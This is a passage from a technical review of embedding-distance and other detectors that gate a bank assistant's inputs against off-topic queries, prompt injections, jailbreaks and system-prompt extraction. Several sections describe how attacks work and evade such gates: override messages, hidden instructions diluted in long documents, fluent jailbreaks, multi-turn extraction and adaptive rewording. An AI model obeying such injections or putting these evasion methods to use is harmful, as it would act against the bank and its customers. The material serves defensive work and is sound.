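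In a related test of language models, Tao and colleagues compared a model's next-token predictions after the clean text with those after the corrupted text. Their measure runs from 0 for identical predictions to about 0.69 for completely different ones. At 10% noise, it averaged 0.30 for changed characters and 0.17 for missing words. Changed characters therefore disturb language models more than missing words do, as is also true of sentence encoders. But the test only measures predictions of the token that follows the text, and perplexity could respond differently.

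In the AP-OOD tests on the Pile, perplexity had a higher AUROC than kNN on four of five collections. Perplexity may do worse for a bank, whose queries cover one subject, because fluent text on any other subject can have low perplexity.

### From other subjects to neighbouring intents

Li and colleagues compared detectors on Llama 2 7B, an open language model from 2023, using OOD texts that were increasingly similar to the ID ones. The first two columns of results are for detectors based on cosine distance and Mahalanobis distance, which are related to the kNN distance but not the same as it. The third is for a linear classifier they trained on examples of ID and OOD texts. The table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of ID texts that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD texts.

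| ID texts | Cosine | Mahalanobis | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.9957 (3%) | 0.9991 (0.5%) | 1.0000 (0%) |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.8657 (70%) | 0.9997 (0.2%) | 0.9858 (0%) |
| CLINC150 travel queries | 0.6358 (97%) | 0.8609 (75%) | 1.0000 (0%) |
| CLINC150 banking queries | 0.5335 (96%) | 0.7985 (96%) | 0.9999 (0%) |
| Banking77, 38 of 77 intents | 0.4180 (100%) | 0.6713 (83%) | 0.9582 (18%) |

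On film reviews, both the cosine and Mahalanobis distances separate the texts almost perfectly. On the Banking77 split, the cosine detector is worse than chance because it tends to rank unsupported banking queries as slightly more familiar than supported ones. The Mahalanobis detector does better, but to catch 95% of the unsupported queries, it would also have to reject most of the supported ones.

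The linear classifier appears to solve the problem, but it needs OOD examples. However, in a second experiment on the same 38 and 39 intents, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of only 0.45 for a classifier of this kind. It isn't clear which difference in set-up explains the conflict between the two results. One risk is that a classifier learns features that separate its particular OOD examples from ID texts but don't separate other OOD texts. A bank that trained a classifier with mortgage requests as its OOD examples couldn't assume that it would also catch questions about share dealing.

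In the second experiment, with a 5% target for false deferrals, a kNN score rejected only 9% of unsupported Banking77 queries and had an AUROC of 0.60. At the same target, it did much better on OOD texts that were less similar to the ID data. With film reviews as ID and sentences from a German-English translation collection as OOD, it had an AUROC of 0.99 and rejected 98% of the OOD texts. With travel queries as ID and banking queries as OOD, it had an AUROC of 0.94 and rejected 67%.

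kNN's near failure on Banking77 was specific to one kind of embedding. With Gulati and colleagues' fine-tuned sentence encoder, kNN had an AUROC above 0.92 on similar splits. The table shows the corresponding performance at a strict operating point.

| ID texts | OOD texts | AUROC | ID texts deferred to catch 95% of OOD texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, all 150 intents | Queries outside every intent | 0.979 | 11% |
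| Banking77, a quarter of the intents | The other intents | 0.932 | 34% |
| Banking77, half the intents | The other intents | 0.923 | 34% |
| Banking77, three quarters of the intents | The other intents | 0.923 | 38% |
| News items, two of four categories | The other categories | 0.838 | 46% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.92, a gate can defer many ID messages. If 900 ID messages and 100 OOD ones arrived, a gate with the Banking77 error rates would defer about 306 ID messages to catch 95 of the OOD ones. Fewer than a quarter of the messages that reached staff would be OOD. At the CLINC150 rate, the gate would defer about 98 ID messages.

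Subject matter probably explains the difference between the two collections. CLINC150's 150 intents cover several areas of life, and its OOD queries fall outside all of them. Banking77's supported and unsupported queries are all about banking. A bank should expect its gate's results to be closer to those on CLINC150 for questions about the weather, and at best like those on Banking77 for requests for services it doesn't offer through the assistant. If a few services account for most of these unsupported requests, the bank may do better to list those services and train a classifier to recognise requests for them.

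### Reworded queries

In the same experiment by Li and colleagues, the kNN score rejected 73% of the reworded but supported queries, with an AUROC of 0.95. The Mahalanobis detector rejected all of them, and the linear classifier rejected only 13%.

Style therefore affected both distances more than intent did. This matters because some customers now have an AI assistant write their messages.

A sentence encoder may handle rewording better. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reword 150 questions about COVID-19 vaccines with as few of the original words as possible. Their detector, which used sentence embeddings, accepted 134 of the reworded questions, but it was not a kNN gate, and its training data may have included the originals. A bank can run a similar test by rewording a few hundred calibration queries with a language model and counting how many the gate defers.

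### Distance from a knowledge base

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a knowledge base, such as a bank's help articles, and gives the closest passages to the language model along with the question. If the knowledge base contains nothing relevant, the search still returns the closest passages, and the model may write a fluent answer based on them.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested gates for such systems in 16 domains, including vaccine questions from a real chatbot's logs. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the embeddings to a few directions, either those with the most variation or those along which ID and OOD training queries differed most. One of their detectors draws a ball around the new query in this smaller space and takes a majority vote among the labelled training queries inside it. If the ball is empty, the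 detector treats the query as OOD. The table compares this detector's accuracy, using about 13 directions of the second kind, with that of kNN in all 768 dimensions.

| Test | kNN | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine questions against other subjects | 0.976 | 0.985 |
| Technical forum questions (StackExchange) against other subjects | 0.958 | 0.913 |
| Web search questions (MS MARCO) against other subjects | 0.935 | 0.876 |
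| Vaccine questions against generated attacks | 0.743 | 0.937 |
| Substance-use questions against generated attacks | 0.771 | 0.870 |
| Real messages from 4chan users to the vaccine chatbot | 0.706 | 0.761 |

Both detectors do well when the OOD queries come from other subjects. kNN does much worse on the attacks, which GPT-4o wrote as brief, often hostile messages, many of them about COVID-19. Their brevity or the subject they share with the ID queries could reduce their distance to the nearest ID queries.

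The 4chan messages are malicious messages that users of the forum sent to the chatbot in a real incident. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues labelled 201 of them by hand, because the knowledge base could answer some. No method scored above 0.771. Two of the geometric rules and an unrelated baseline had the same accuracy, 0.766, which suggests that they rejected every message and that about 77% of the messages were OOD. If so, kNN was less accurate than rejecting every message.

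Generated attacks were also a poor substitute for real ones in training. A detector trained on vaccine questions and generated attacks caught only 48 of 150 messages from 4chan. GPT-4o, prompted to judge whether each message was within the knowledge base's scope, caught 89, but it rejected 24 of the 150 valid questions, while the detector rejected 16. Some of the messages the detector missed may have been answerable, since human raters gave the answers to them an average of 4.54 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.04 for the messages it caught. Even so, a bank that tests its gate only on bad messages written by a language model could badly overestimate how well the gate works. A few dozen real bad messages from its own logs would be a more useful test.

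### Close to the topic, without the answer

The high scores against other subjects show that a gate can recognise a topic, but not that it can recognise a question the knowledge base can answer. If the bank's help pages explain how to send money abroad and how long it takes, but don't mention fees, the question "How much does it cost to send money to Japan?" still lies very close to those pages. The embedding captures the question's subject, and the missing fact is a detail within that subject. For the same reason, a page with last year's fees would be just as close to the question as a page with this year's.

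A customer's question can also be far from the help article that answers it, because the article is long and formal and the question is short. A bank that measures distance to articles should therefore calibrate its threshold on the distances from real questions to those articles, since distances between articles would give the wrong scale.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that answers to questions from outside the knowledge base were often true but did not address the question. For the vaccine chatbot, human raters scored relevance at 4.71 out of 5 for ID questions and 4.37 for OOD ones. Correctness scores were almost the same, at 4.43 and 4.38. For substance use, relevance fell from 3.03 to 2.31. The language model had instructions never to avoid a question, so a system with ordinary instructions might decline more often. The bank's equivalent would be an accurate paragraph about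 transfer times in reply to a question about fees. Catching this requires checking whether the retrieved passage contains the answer.

### Testing how easily the answer changes

A detector can also examine how the language model behaves instead of where the message lies in embedding space. *Polysemantic Dropout*, by Gupta and colleagues, is based on the idea that a specialised model stores knowledge of its own field more redundantly than other knowledge. The model's answers to in-distribution questions should therefore change less when parts of the network are disabled.

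The method first generates a normal answer and finds the most active neurons in one layer. It switches off five of them, generates the answer again, and uses another language model to check whether the meaning has changed. If not, it switches off five more, up to 30. The dropout tolerance is the share of the layer's neurons that must be switched off to change the answer, and a low tolerance suggests an OOD question.

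The full detector does this in three layers and converts each result to a conformal p-value. It then doubles the average of the three p-values, which keeps the bound on false alarms valid even though the layers are related. For example, p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 average 0.03 and give a combined value of 0.06, so a 5% threshold would not flag the question.

Gupta and colleagues tested two medical models, using questions about COVID-19 and general medical exam questions as the OOD inputs. The AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.91 for EYE-LLaMA, which specialises in eye medicine, and 0.95 and 0.96 for MentaLLaMA, which specialises in mental health. These are good results for OOD questions that are still medical. But all the methods in the comparison used dropout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a kNN distance would have done better or worse.

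The format of the questions may explain some of the detector's success. Answers to multiple-choice questions changed more easily than free-text answers. Multiple-choice questions made up about 41% of the questions whose answers changed after the least damage, but only 10% of those that needed the most. The medical exam questions were all multiple choice, and the detector scored higher on them than on the COVID-19 questions with both models.

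Dropout tolerance is also much slower. With three layers and up to six rounds each, it can require 18 extra answers for one message, each followed by a call to the judging model, whereas a kNN search takes a fraction of a second at most. The bank would also need access to the model's neurons. Dropout tolerance might still be worth trying offline on questions that lie close to the reference set but receive poor answers, because distance can't be used to detect those.

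## Injection attempts and harmful requests

The message telling the bank's assistant to ignore its rules and transfer $5,000 is a direct prompt injection, because the user types the override attempt. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the instruction in material the system reads for its task, such as an email, a web page or an uploaded document. Gupta and Tembey (2026) explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that this can work because a language model receives its instructions and the outside material as one sequence of tokens, with no firm boundary between them. One of their test cases is a support ticket with an ordinary email address, phone number and date, followed by a note to the AI that processes it. A bank that uses a model to summarise tickets for its staff could receive a similar one.

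A harmful request asks for something dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon, and need not challenge the system's instructions. A jailbreak tries to get around a model's safety restrictions, often by wrapping a harmful request in role-play. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these goals because an attacker who achieves one has not necessarily achieved another. Tests of a gate should make the same distinction. An injection may ask for something harmless in itself, such as a reply in German, so a gate's results on harmful requests are weak evidence of how well it detects injections.

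### The argument that attacks must look unusual

Ganguly and colleagues treat attacks as OOD inputs because they think attackers must depart from ordinary language. They say ordinary requests, however varied, fill a fairly compact region of the embedding space, so an attack should fall outside it. A detector built only from ordinary requests could then catch new kinds of attack, while developers of a filter trained on known attacks have to keep adding examples as attackers invent new ones.

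The argument holds only if attacks are unusual and the encoder places them far from ordinary inputs as a result. Some attacks are certainly unusual, such as those produced by *GCG*, an automated method that appends machine-optimised text to a request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) cites a perplexity above 1,000 for about 90% of GCG strings. The same paper also describes "semantic" jailbreaks, which are fluent, have ordinary perplexity and contain no short passage whose removal would stop the attack. Even an unusual attack may lie close to ordinary inputs. For example, a message that falsely claims to come from an administrator is unusual because of the authority it claims, but this may barely affect the output of an encoder trained to group texts by topic. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) observes that most earlier detectors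 rely, explicitly or implicitly, on the assumption that some metric separates benign prompts from jailbreaks.

The best evidence for the argument is a test on 46 harmful requests that attackers had rewritten as innocent-looking study questions. Ganguly and colleagues' full detector, which combines several neighbour statistics, separated these requests from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.98. But one rewriting method produced all 46, so the detector may have detected a shared style. The result also does not show how well the plain kNN distance works alone.

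### Harmful requests near a general reference set

Ganguly and colleagues tested the plain kNN distance on other data. Their reference set was 40,000 general instructions and conversations that they treated as safe, and they measured how well the distance separated harmful texts from held-out safe ones. On five collections of harmful requests, its AUROC was much lower than the 0.77 to 0.84 it reached on toxic text.

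| Harmful requests | AUROC of plain kNN |
|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.672 |
| HarmBench | 0.560 |
| AdvBench | 0.425 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.379 |
| BeaverTails | 0.221 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the harmful prompts tended to lie closer to the reference set than the held-out safe prompts. For BeaverTails, the harmful prompt had the smaller distance in about 78% of random pairs of one harmful and one safe prompt. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than kNN on the other four collections and only slightly better on BeaverTails, so the problem isn't specific to nearest neighbours.

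The form of the prompts probably explains much of this. "Explain how to make a bomb" has the same form as "Explain how to make bread", and the reference set contains many short instructions like these. Some of the held-out safe prompts are long or specialised and have few close neighbours. Toxic social-media posts look less like instructions, which may be why kNN did better on them.

The fixed-threshold results are just as poor. The paper reports error rates of 95.5% to 100% for kNN on the five collections, defined as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. The figures look more like the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. Every rate reported for HarmBench, across some 20 detectors, is a multiple of 0.5%, which would follow from dividing by 200 harmful prompts but would be a strange coincidence with 15,000 safe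 ones. Under either definition, a gate with this threshold would be useless.

Shared data may explain part of the BeaverTails result. The paper's main text names three sources for the safe set, but its appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, which would supply a quarter of the 40,000 texts. Ganguly and colleagues say elsewhere that even the preferred replies in this collection contain a lot of toxic material, including lists of profanities. Harmful prompts would then have close neighbours in the safe set, and even closer ones if BeaverTails drew on the same conversations. Rerunning the test without hh-rlhf would check this. All five scores might rise, though short harmful instructions would still resemble short safe ones.

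These collections do not measure prompt injection, since a request for a bomb recipe doesn't try to replace a system's instructions. The reference set is also far broader than a bank's. Most of these prompts would be off-domain for BankHelper, so its gate would probably catch many of them. A request that is both harmful and about banking, such as how to open an account in someone else's name, is more likely to get through.

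### Tests on injected text

Ideally, the bank would have a test of plain kNN that uses one assistant's past queries as the reference set and injection attempts as the OOD inputs. The closest published experiments use related distances or different vectors.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026) present a detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. It records how the last token's vector changes from each layer of the language model to the next, then uses a form of Mahalanobis distance to measure how far these changes are from those for clean texts. They tested it on an email assistant and a service that answers questions about program code, with 100 clean texts for each. They trained the detector on 80 clean texts and tested it on the other 20, along with versions containing an injection, and rotated the groups so that every text was tested.

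The detector caught every injection written in plain text, on all four models, in both the emails and the code service. It also caught all the malicious code injected into the emails. In the code service, where code is normal, it caught 43% of the code injections with Llama-3 8B, 88% with Qwen2.5-7B, 91% with Gemma-2 9B and 100% with Qwen2.5-14B. So an injection was sometimes much harder to detect when it resembled the system's usual material. Length does not explain the results, because within pairs of clean and injected texts, larger increases in length tended to go with smaller increases in the score.

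False alarms were frequent. The threshold was set to flag 10% of clean texts, but in the paper's largest set of tests, on models with hidden backdoors, the detector flagged an average of 12% to 16% of them, depending on the model. If the bank received 10,000 messages, including ten injections, a detector with these rates would defer about 1,200 to 1,600 valid messages along with the ten attacks, so fewer than 1% of the deferred messages would be attacks.

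Min and colleagues also tested their detector on jailbreaks, using 200 general instructions as the clean texts. It caught 92% to 100% of prompts based on a well-known role-play template. On Llama-3, it flagged only 27% of harmful requests without that framing. These results fit the atypicality argument for elaborate attacks but count against it for plain harmful requests.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) used the local outlier factor to detect injections. This method compares how sparse the data are around an input with how sparse they are around its 20 nearest neighbours. The detector used the predictions a language model forms at successive layers rather than sentence embeddings, and was trained on clean prompts only. Its AUROC was about 0.99 on five classification tasks but much lower on tasks that test knowledge, such as science questions. *Eliciting Latent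 Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which introduced this detector, found that a simpler one based on distance in a single layer did about as well on most tasks. Neither result gives the false deferral rate at a threshold a bank could use.

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* by Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measures the distance between an injected text and a clean version of the same text, which the bank doesn't contain when a message arrives. On emails from a public injection challenge, it caught 82% to 95% of injections and flagged 1.7% to 5.5% of clean texts, depending on the encoder. These figures look the most encouraging, but Sekar and colleagues also fine-tuned their encoders on injected examples. Their threshold rule aimed to flag about half of all pairs, and half of the test pairs did contain injections. That target would be unsuitable for real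 traffic because attacks are rare there.

Labelled examples of attacks don't guarantee accurate detection. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024) trained classifiers on the embeddings of benign and malicious prompts, and the best had an AUROC of only 0.764. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026) report better results from *kNNGuard*, which stores both safe and unsafe prompts and so uses more than the plain nearest-neighbour distance.

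### Attacks that are merely off-topic

Injection attempts are easier to catch in a narrow assistant than in a general one. If someone tells BankHelper to forget its rules and write a pirate story, the gate may well defer the message because none of the stored queries mention pirates, even if it can't recognise the attempt to override the rules. *PromptShield* (2025) argues that trained detectors are similarly easier to build for one application than for a provider that also has to let through every kind of ordinary chat. *PromptSleuth* (2025) builds a dedicated defence on the same idea, using a language model to list the tasks in a message and raising an alarm if any of them is unrelated to the application's purpose.

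Off-topic attacks may also be the least likely to work. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested injections in material that agents read while using tools. In the five scenarios where the attack never succeeded, the injected request was remote from the agent's task, such as secretly copying an outsider into a thank-you email. This pattern was noticed only afterwards, and the experiment did not vary the remoteness of the request separately, so the evidence is tentative.

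Testing other detectors, Gupta and Tembey also found that a detector can be good at spotting conspicuous attacks but poor at spotting successful ones. They split 2,000 injections by whether the model obeyed and compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless texts. One detector, trained to tell clean inputs from injected ones, had an AUROC of 0.898 for failed attacks on a Qwen model but only 0.637 for successful ones. Another, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from its original instruction, had 0.691 for failed attacks and 0.949 for successful ones.

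A bank that tests its gate on a public list of attacks should first run them against its own assistant with the gate switched off. The useful number is the gate's detection rate on the attacks that succeed, which could be far below its rate on the whole list.

### A short instruction in a long document

Indirect injections are harder to catch with a gate that embeds a whole document at once. Suppose an encoder averages token vectors of equal length, where the vectors for ordinary tokens all point in one direction and those for the 20 tokens of an injected instruction point at right angles to it. The table shows the distance between the document's scaled embedding and that of the ordinary text alone.

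| Ordinary tokens | Injected tokens | Distance from the ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 20 | 1.41 |

A text's kNN distance cannot change by more than its embedding moves. If the 1,000-token document had a kNN distance of 0.40 before the attack, it has at most 0.42 afterwards, so a threshold of 0.50 does not flag it. With a real encoder, the shift could be larger or smaller. Many encoders truncate their input after a fixed number of tokens, so an instruction beyond that point does not affect the embedding.

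Trained detectors can show a similar effect. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), one detector scored a harmlessly worded instruction 0.523 on its own but 0.070 inside an ordinary document. Meaningless padding of the same length raised the score, so length alone did not cause the drop. Min and colleagues' detector, however, caught the plain-text injections inside emails without splitting the emails up. It reads the language model's state at the last token, which is not a simple average but depends on how the model has processed the whole text.

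With an ordinary sentence encoder, the bank can split each document into passages and score them separately, so that an injected instruction makes up more of the text being scored. The reference set must also contain passages, because distances between short passages and whole documents are on a different scale. Overlapping the passages reduces the risk that a split cuts an instruction in two.

Scoring by passage also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a clean document has 20 passages, and each independently has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A better procedure is to take the largest passage distance in each calibration document and apply the conformal rule to those values. This keeps the average false deferral rate for documents at or below 5%, but it raises the threshold, so the gate will miss more injections. Long documents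 will still trigger the gate more often than short ones, so the bank may need separate thresholds by length. Legal notices and email signatures are also likely to have large distances unless the reference set contains plenty of them.

Some defences compare a passage with its surroundings rather than with a reference set. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) scores each sentence by how it relates to the trusted instruction and to the rest of the document, then removes outliers. Because the scores are judged relative to the document, a suspicion score of 0.20 counts as extreme where the average is 0.01. The method can remove a harmless sentence from a clean document, though the paper reports that this barely affected the model's performance. *MINE* (2026) keeps the passages most closely connected to the user's instruction, assuming that injected passages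 have little to do with it and are more scattered in embedding space. Both methods let the system use the rest of the document, whereas a gate that defers the whole document blocks a customer's valid question along with the attack.

Even for a direct message, the bank should hold embeddings of only the text that could contain the attack, because a long, unchanging system prompt would make any change in the embedding smaller. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) raises this issue for Google's trained classifier, which took the full prompt as input even though the system prompt and conversation history had little bearing on whether a retrieved email contained an injection.

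### Attackers who adapt

All of these detection rates come from fixed collections of attacks. An attacker who suspects that a bank uses a distance gate can write in the ordinary language of banking customers and ask for something that sounds like a normal service. The conformal guarantee doesn't protect against this, because it limits only the share of valid queries the gate defers. An attacker can also look for the kind of attack that a detector scores lowest. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tests a trained classifier built on text embeddings. At its default threshold, the classifier was worst at detecting structured prompts from a method called DrAttack. A much lower threshold caught all of them with no false alarms on 2,000 benign prompts, but an operator would need examples of the attack to know that the default was too high.

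In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a gate based on confidence rather than distance. It raised an alarm when a language model was unsure how to classify a news article. Successful injections usually lowered the model's confidence, and the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, however, the gate missed 36% to 73% of the hijacks caused by a simple injected note on three language models. When they changed the note to evade the gate, which required no access to the model, it missed 95% to 100%. These percentages don't transfer to kNN, because distance and confidence are different signals, but a high AUROC on non-adaptive attacks is weak evidence that a gate will detect attacks designed to evade it.

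An attacker can also spread an attack over several messages. Someone trying to extract the system prompt might ask about the assistant's guidelines, then for more detail, then for the exact wording. Each question looks harmless, so a gate that scores each message separately cannot detect the pattern. Nayan and colleagues link every query to the most similar earlier one in the same session and train a classifier on the resulting network. In mixed traffic, their detector caught 91% to 100% of extraction attempts and flagged at most 3.4% of benign queries. It also uses nearest neighbours, but a close neighbour can be a sign of an attack.

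Each deferral gives a persistent attacker some information about where the threshold lies. The bank can slow probing by limiting repeated attempts and giving the same reply for every deferral. Neither measure stops an attacker whose first message sounds ordinary.

### Using the gate with injection defences

Dedicated defences have weaknesses too, so the gate can still be useful as an extra check. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on 255 attacks, many chosen to be difficult, and 195 benign inputs. One trained detector missed 10% of attacks but let through only 36% of benign inputs. Another missed 23% of attacks and let through 67% of benign inputs. GPT-4o, an older language model prompted to act as a judge, missed 12% of attacks and let through 98% of benign inputs, but each call took about 1.5 seconds. A system that ran fast detectors first and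 called the judge when their results were uncertain missed 6% of attacks and let through 93% of benign inputs, in about 60% of the judge's total time.

False alarms usually go to a slower second check. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found that standard detectors built on a model's internal vectors flagged 41% to 80% of conversations without an injection. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced this to 4% to 27%. They also found that text length and position in the conversation alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. The bank should therefore test its gate on pairs of messages that differ only in the injection, as Min and colleagues did.

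A large kNN distance is a good reason to examine a message more closely, but a message should never skip the injection check because its distance is small. Attacks that resemble normal banking requests are the most likely to pass the gate, and may also be the most likely to succeed. If the bank can run only one slow check, it should use that check on messages that could trigger an action, whatever their distance.

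Other measures don't depend on detection. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the adapted note hijacked the model on nearly all articles, but on only 1% to 3% when the system message marked the article as data and told the model not to follow instructions inside it. Limiting what the assistant can do is more reliable still, because an assistant with no access to the payment system cannot transfer $5,000, however persuasive the message is. The same limits should apply to any system that receives deferred messages from the gate. If the gate passes a suspicious message to a stronger model with access to customer accounts, an injection can do more damage.

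## Detectors that add information to the plain distance

The kNN distance of a request for mortgage advice or a fluent injection attempt is often too small to trigger a deferral. Several recent detectors add other information, such as the other messages in a batch, labelled examples of bad messages, or the start of the model's reply. Each addition has a drawback, and some of the published gains depend on test conditions that would not occur with a live assistant.

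### Four statistics from three encoders

The full detector in *Trust The Typical*, by Ganguly and colleagues, embeds every text with three different encoders, so a message that looks ordinary in one encoder's embedding may still stand out in another's. For each encoder, it computes the same four statistics that *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) used to detect unusual images.

For the first two statistics, imagine a ball around each stored text, just large enough to reach that text's own k-th nearest stored neighbour.

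- Precision is 1 if the message falls inside at least one of these balls, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of balls that contain the message, divided by k times the number of stored texts.

The other two use a ball around the message itself, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other messages in the same batch.

- Recall is the share of stored texts that fall inside this ball.
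- Coverage is 1 if the ball contains at least one stored text, and 0 otherwise.

The terms precision, recall, density and coverage have other meanings elsewhere, and coverage here is unrelated to ID coverage. Precision shows only whether density is above zero, and coverage shows only whether recall is above zero, so density and recall contain nearly all the information in the four measures.

The table applies the definitions to the toy reference set, with stored vectors at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees and k = 3.

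| Message | Rest of the batch | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25° | 5°, 15°, 35°, 50° | 1 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 120° | 5°, 15°, 35°, 50° | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 120° | 110°, 115°, 125°, 130° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the kNN distance, precision and density adapt to how crowded each region is. A stored query on a rare topic has a large ball, so a new query on that topic can fall inside it even if the two are fairly far apart. But a stray entry also gets a large ball. If the reference set included the nonsense message at 118 degrees, its ball would extend from 20 to 216 degrees, and every message in that range would have a precision of 1.

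The detector learns which values are normal from safe texts alone. It uses half of these texts as the reference set and computes 12 numbers (four statistics for each of three encoders) for each text in the other half. It then fits either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around most of the normal values) to those numbers. The detector treats a message as suspicious if its 12 numbers fit this model poorly.

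### Strong results that depend on the batch

On OffensEval, a set of offensive social-media posts, the better version of the detector had an error rate of 2.0%, compared with 90% for plain kNN. On the harmful requests in BeaverTails, the two versions had error rates of 78% and 88%. PolyGuard, a classifier trained on labelled harmful prompts, did slightly better there, at 73%.

The paper defines these rates as the share of safe prompts flagged at 95% detection, but the arithmetic suggests they are something else, as with the kNN results on HarmBench. In the test on 46 harmful requests disguised as study questions, the reported rate of 4.35% matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. In another test, 22.17% matches 133 of 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. So the 2.0% is probably the share of offensive posts that the detector missed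 while accepting 95% of safe prompts.

Ganguly and colleagues also ran the detector with only some of the statistics, on four sets of harmful text.

| Statistics used | Error rate | Needs other messages? |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.1% to 1.6% | Yes |
| Recall and coverage | 0.1% to 3.9% | Yes |
| Precision and density | 21% to 35% | No |

Most of the accuracy therefore came from comparing test messages with one another. The paper does not say whether safe and harmful prompts shared a batch, and reports no test on single messages. If the detector scored thousands of offensive posts together, each post would have had many similar posts close by, so its ball would have been small and contained few safe texts, as in the last row of the toy table.

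Recall and coverage cannot, however, help to detect a single attack in a batch of otherwise ordinary messages. Suppose one attack arrives with 31 ordinary messages. The ordinary messages and the stored texts come from the same distribution, so any of them is equally likely to be the attack's nearest neighbour, its second nearest, and so on, wherever the attack lies in the embedding space. Recall and coverage therefore follow the same distribution for the attack as for an ordinary message. In the second row of the toy table, for example, the message at 120 degrees has a recall of 0.6, which is exactly the average, k/n, for a batch of n messages.

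Recall and coverage are not defined for a message that arrives alone. The bank could score it alongside a fixed set of past customer queries, but the two statistics would be no more informative than in the batch of 32. For single messages, the error rates of 21% to 35% are a more realistic guide than 2%. They are still much lower than plain kNN's rates of over 80% on toxic text, so the three encoders and the fitted model may be worth having without the batch statistics.

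Batch statistics can also cause false deferrals. If the bank's app goes down and 200 customers ask about it within a few minutes, their messages will lie very close together. The balls around them will be tiny and may contain no stored queries, so the gate could defer all 200. Average recall also depends on batch size. With k = 5, it is 0.00025 in a batch of 20,000 and 0.16 in a batch of 32, so the bank would have to learn the normal values from batches the same size as those it scores in use.

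Comparing messages with each other is better suited to a separate monitor that looks for waves of attacks. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing whether a collection of prompts differs from benign traffic, because attackers who keep adjusting their prompts can evade checks on single messages. The paper identifies dilution as a difficulty, since a few attacks barely change the distribution of a large batch.

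### The cost of three encoders

Running three encoders takes more computation than running one, but the delay is modest. On an H200 graphics card, the detector took 60 to 156 milliseconds to score a batch of 8 to 64 texts. Ganguly and colleagues also built it into vLLM, a program for running language models, where it checked replies about every 20 words in batches of 32. This added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. These tests used a very small language model and did not measure how many harmful replies the detector caught.

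The choice of encoder may matter more than the paper suggests. The paper describes performance as strong across different encoders, but in its tests with larger embedding models, the error rate on OffensEval rose from about 2% to between 28% and 41%. This was still far lower than the error rates of the other distance-based detectors with the same models. A bank that replaced an encoder with a newer one would need to retest the whole detector.

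### Comparing a message with safe and unsafe examples

kNNGuard, the detector by Abdelfattah and colleagues, stores about 50 labelled prompts, some safe and some unsafe. It finds a new prompt's nearest neighbours among them in two kinds of space, the internal activations of a language model at several layers and the output of a text encoder, and combines the scores. The language model needs no further training. An operator can adapt the detector to a new subject by replacing the labelled prompts, which takes under ten seconds of processing.

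Labelled examples of unsupported requests can help a detector reject similar requests that lie close to valid queries. Suppose a system doesn't support mortgage questions, and it receives one that is 0.30 from the nearest supported query and 0.15 from the nearest stored mortgage question. A detector that only checks whether the distance to the nearest supported query is below 0.50 accepts the request. A detector that compares the two distances can reject it because it is closer to the unsupported example.

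This comparison can fail on unfamiliar messages. If a message is 0.90 from the nearest safe example and 0.95 from the nearest unsafe one, the comparison labels it safe, whereas the plain gate defers it. The bank could use both rules, deferring a message if it is far from every supported query or closer to an unsupported query than to any supported one.

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested kNNGuard in six domains covering both off-topic prompts and attacks. Its F1 scores were similar to or better than those of leading detectors fine-tuned for the purpose. It ran 2.7 times as fast as the best comparable detector and 10 times as fast as a fine-tuned safety classifier.

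F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged messages that are bad, so it depends on how common bad messages are in the test. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of valid messages has an F1 of 0.92 if half of all messages are attacks, but only 0.26 if 1% are. The bank should therefore measure the detection rate and the false deferral rate separately on its own traffic.

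### Storing harmful queries instead of safe ones

The detector in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* stores harmful queries, rather than in-distribution ones, as its reference set and blocks any message close to them. It represents each message by the probabilities that a language model gives to possible first tokens of its reply, rather than by a sentence embedding. "Dark knowledge" is the information in the probabilities of tokens other than the most likely one.

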